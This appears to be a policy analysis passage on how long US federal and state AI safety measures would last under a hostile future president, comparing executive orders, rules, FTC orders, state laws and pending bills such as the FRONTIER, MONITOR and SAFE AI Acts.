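Some measures end without anyone revoking them. The technology emergency Trump declared in 2019 lapses each May unless the president renews it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force Trump created in October 2026 has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the task force closed and nobody repeated the demand, a developer could stop the audits.

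A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but may choose to keep it. Biden kept Trump's 2019 order on foreign technology for his whole term, and Trump kept Biden's order on investment in Chinese AI. Both orders were directed mainly at China. The new president might also find the secret testing framework useful, whatever he or she said about it during the campaign.

### Rules, contracts, statutes and state laws

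A final rule under the Administrative Procedure Act is the most durable measure a president can put in place without Congress. It gets harder to repeal as companies build compliance systems around it, because a successor has to justify disrupting what they have come to rely on. But a rule can't outlast the statute that authorizes it, so a reporting rule under the Defense Production Act would lose most of its force if Congress let that Act expire.

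A federal contract offers limited security because the government can normally terminate it for convenience if it pays for the work already done. A developer's public promises can last longer, because people other than the president can hold the company to them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and state attorneys general.

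The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can respond to a company's broken promise with a binding order. Its orders against deceptive companies usually run for 20 years, so a developer that accepted one in 2027 would remain under it through five presidential elections, unless a later commission formally reopened it.

Only Congress can repeal a statute, but the statute's wording determines how much a hostile president can neglect it. An agency that "may" set safety standards under the statute can decline to, but if it "shall" set them by a given date, someone harmed by the delay can ask a court to order it to act. The Supreme Court limited such suits in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) to specific steps that the law requires, so a general duty to promote safe AI would be nearly impossible to enforce.

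State law is the only kind of measure that a new president cannot change directly, and state attorneys general do not answer to the White House. California's SB 53 also provides a backstop. It lets a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but developers would have to report to California again if a president later scrapped that standard. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

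State legislatures can change their minds, though, as Colorado's did, and Congress can override them. States also have no classified intelligence about foreign hackers and can't control exports. A requirement to submit models to federal national security testers is likely to survive a president who opposes it only if it is in a federal statute.

### The bills that would supply the missing authority

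In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Its letter, which ARI (2026) published, also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of the leading bills. Hashim and colleagues compare the first three bills in the table, and Roll Call describes the fourth.

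| Bill | Status | What it would let the government do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The July version is in House committees; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it | Oversee outside evaluations and block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Require approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Set safety standards, place evaluators inside companies and block releases |
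| CAISI bill | The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June | Keep CAISI as a permanent office |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* defines that risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million. Commerce had no statute this explicit to rely on when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

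That version was weaker on durability. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that a new Under Secretary for AI Security would make the rules and license the auditors. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and could presumably dismiss one who was too strict. A critical essay on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the policy newsletter Policy Gradients noted. If a president had then neglected the federal system, the public would have had little else to rely on. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, has not formally joined it.

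Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If a statute plainly required approval, the government would no longer have to rely on the DPA for that power, and the major-questions objection would mostly disappear. The free-speech objection to approval systems would remain.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. It would let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would help it last, because injured companies could presumably sue just as easily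 under a president who opposed the act. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The bill on CAISI is the least ambitious and perhaps the easiest to pass. It would stop a future Commerce Secretary from abolishing the office by memo, though developers could apparently still refuse its tests. It would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill would also rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

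*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. All pending bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

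An emergency power to stop a dangerous model has the best prospects, because all three broader bills include some version of it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

Conner's article for the Center for American Progress recommends attaching conditions to any such power, including public disclosure, review by a court and possibly a congressional override. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) complicates the override, because it held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote, without sending the president a bill to sign or veto. Congress could instead make each restriction expire after 30 days unless a new law extended it.

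Start dates also affect how well a statute would survive a handover. Suppose Trump signed one of these bills on 1 July 2027. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days, until 28 December 2027, to write the main rules, which would leave more than a year to put them into practice before the handover. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after signing, on 1 January 2029. A new president would take office 19 days later and could decide how seriously to enforce its duties.
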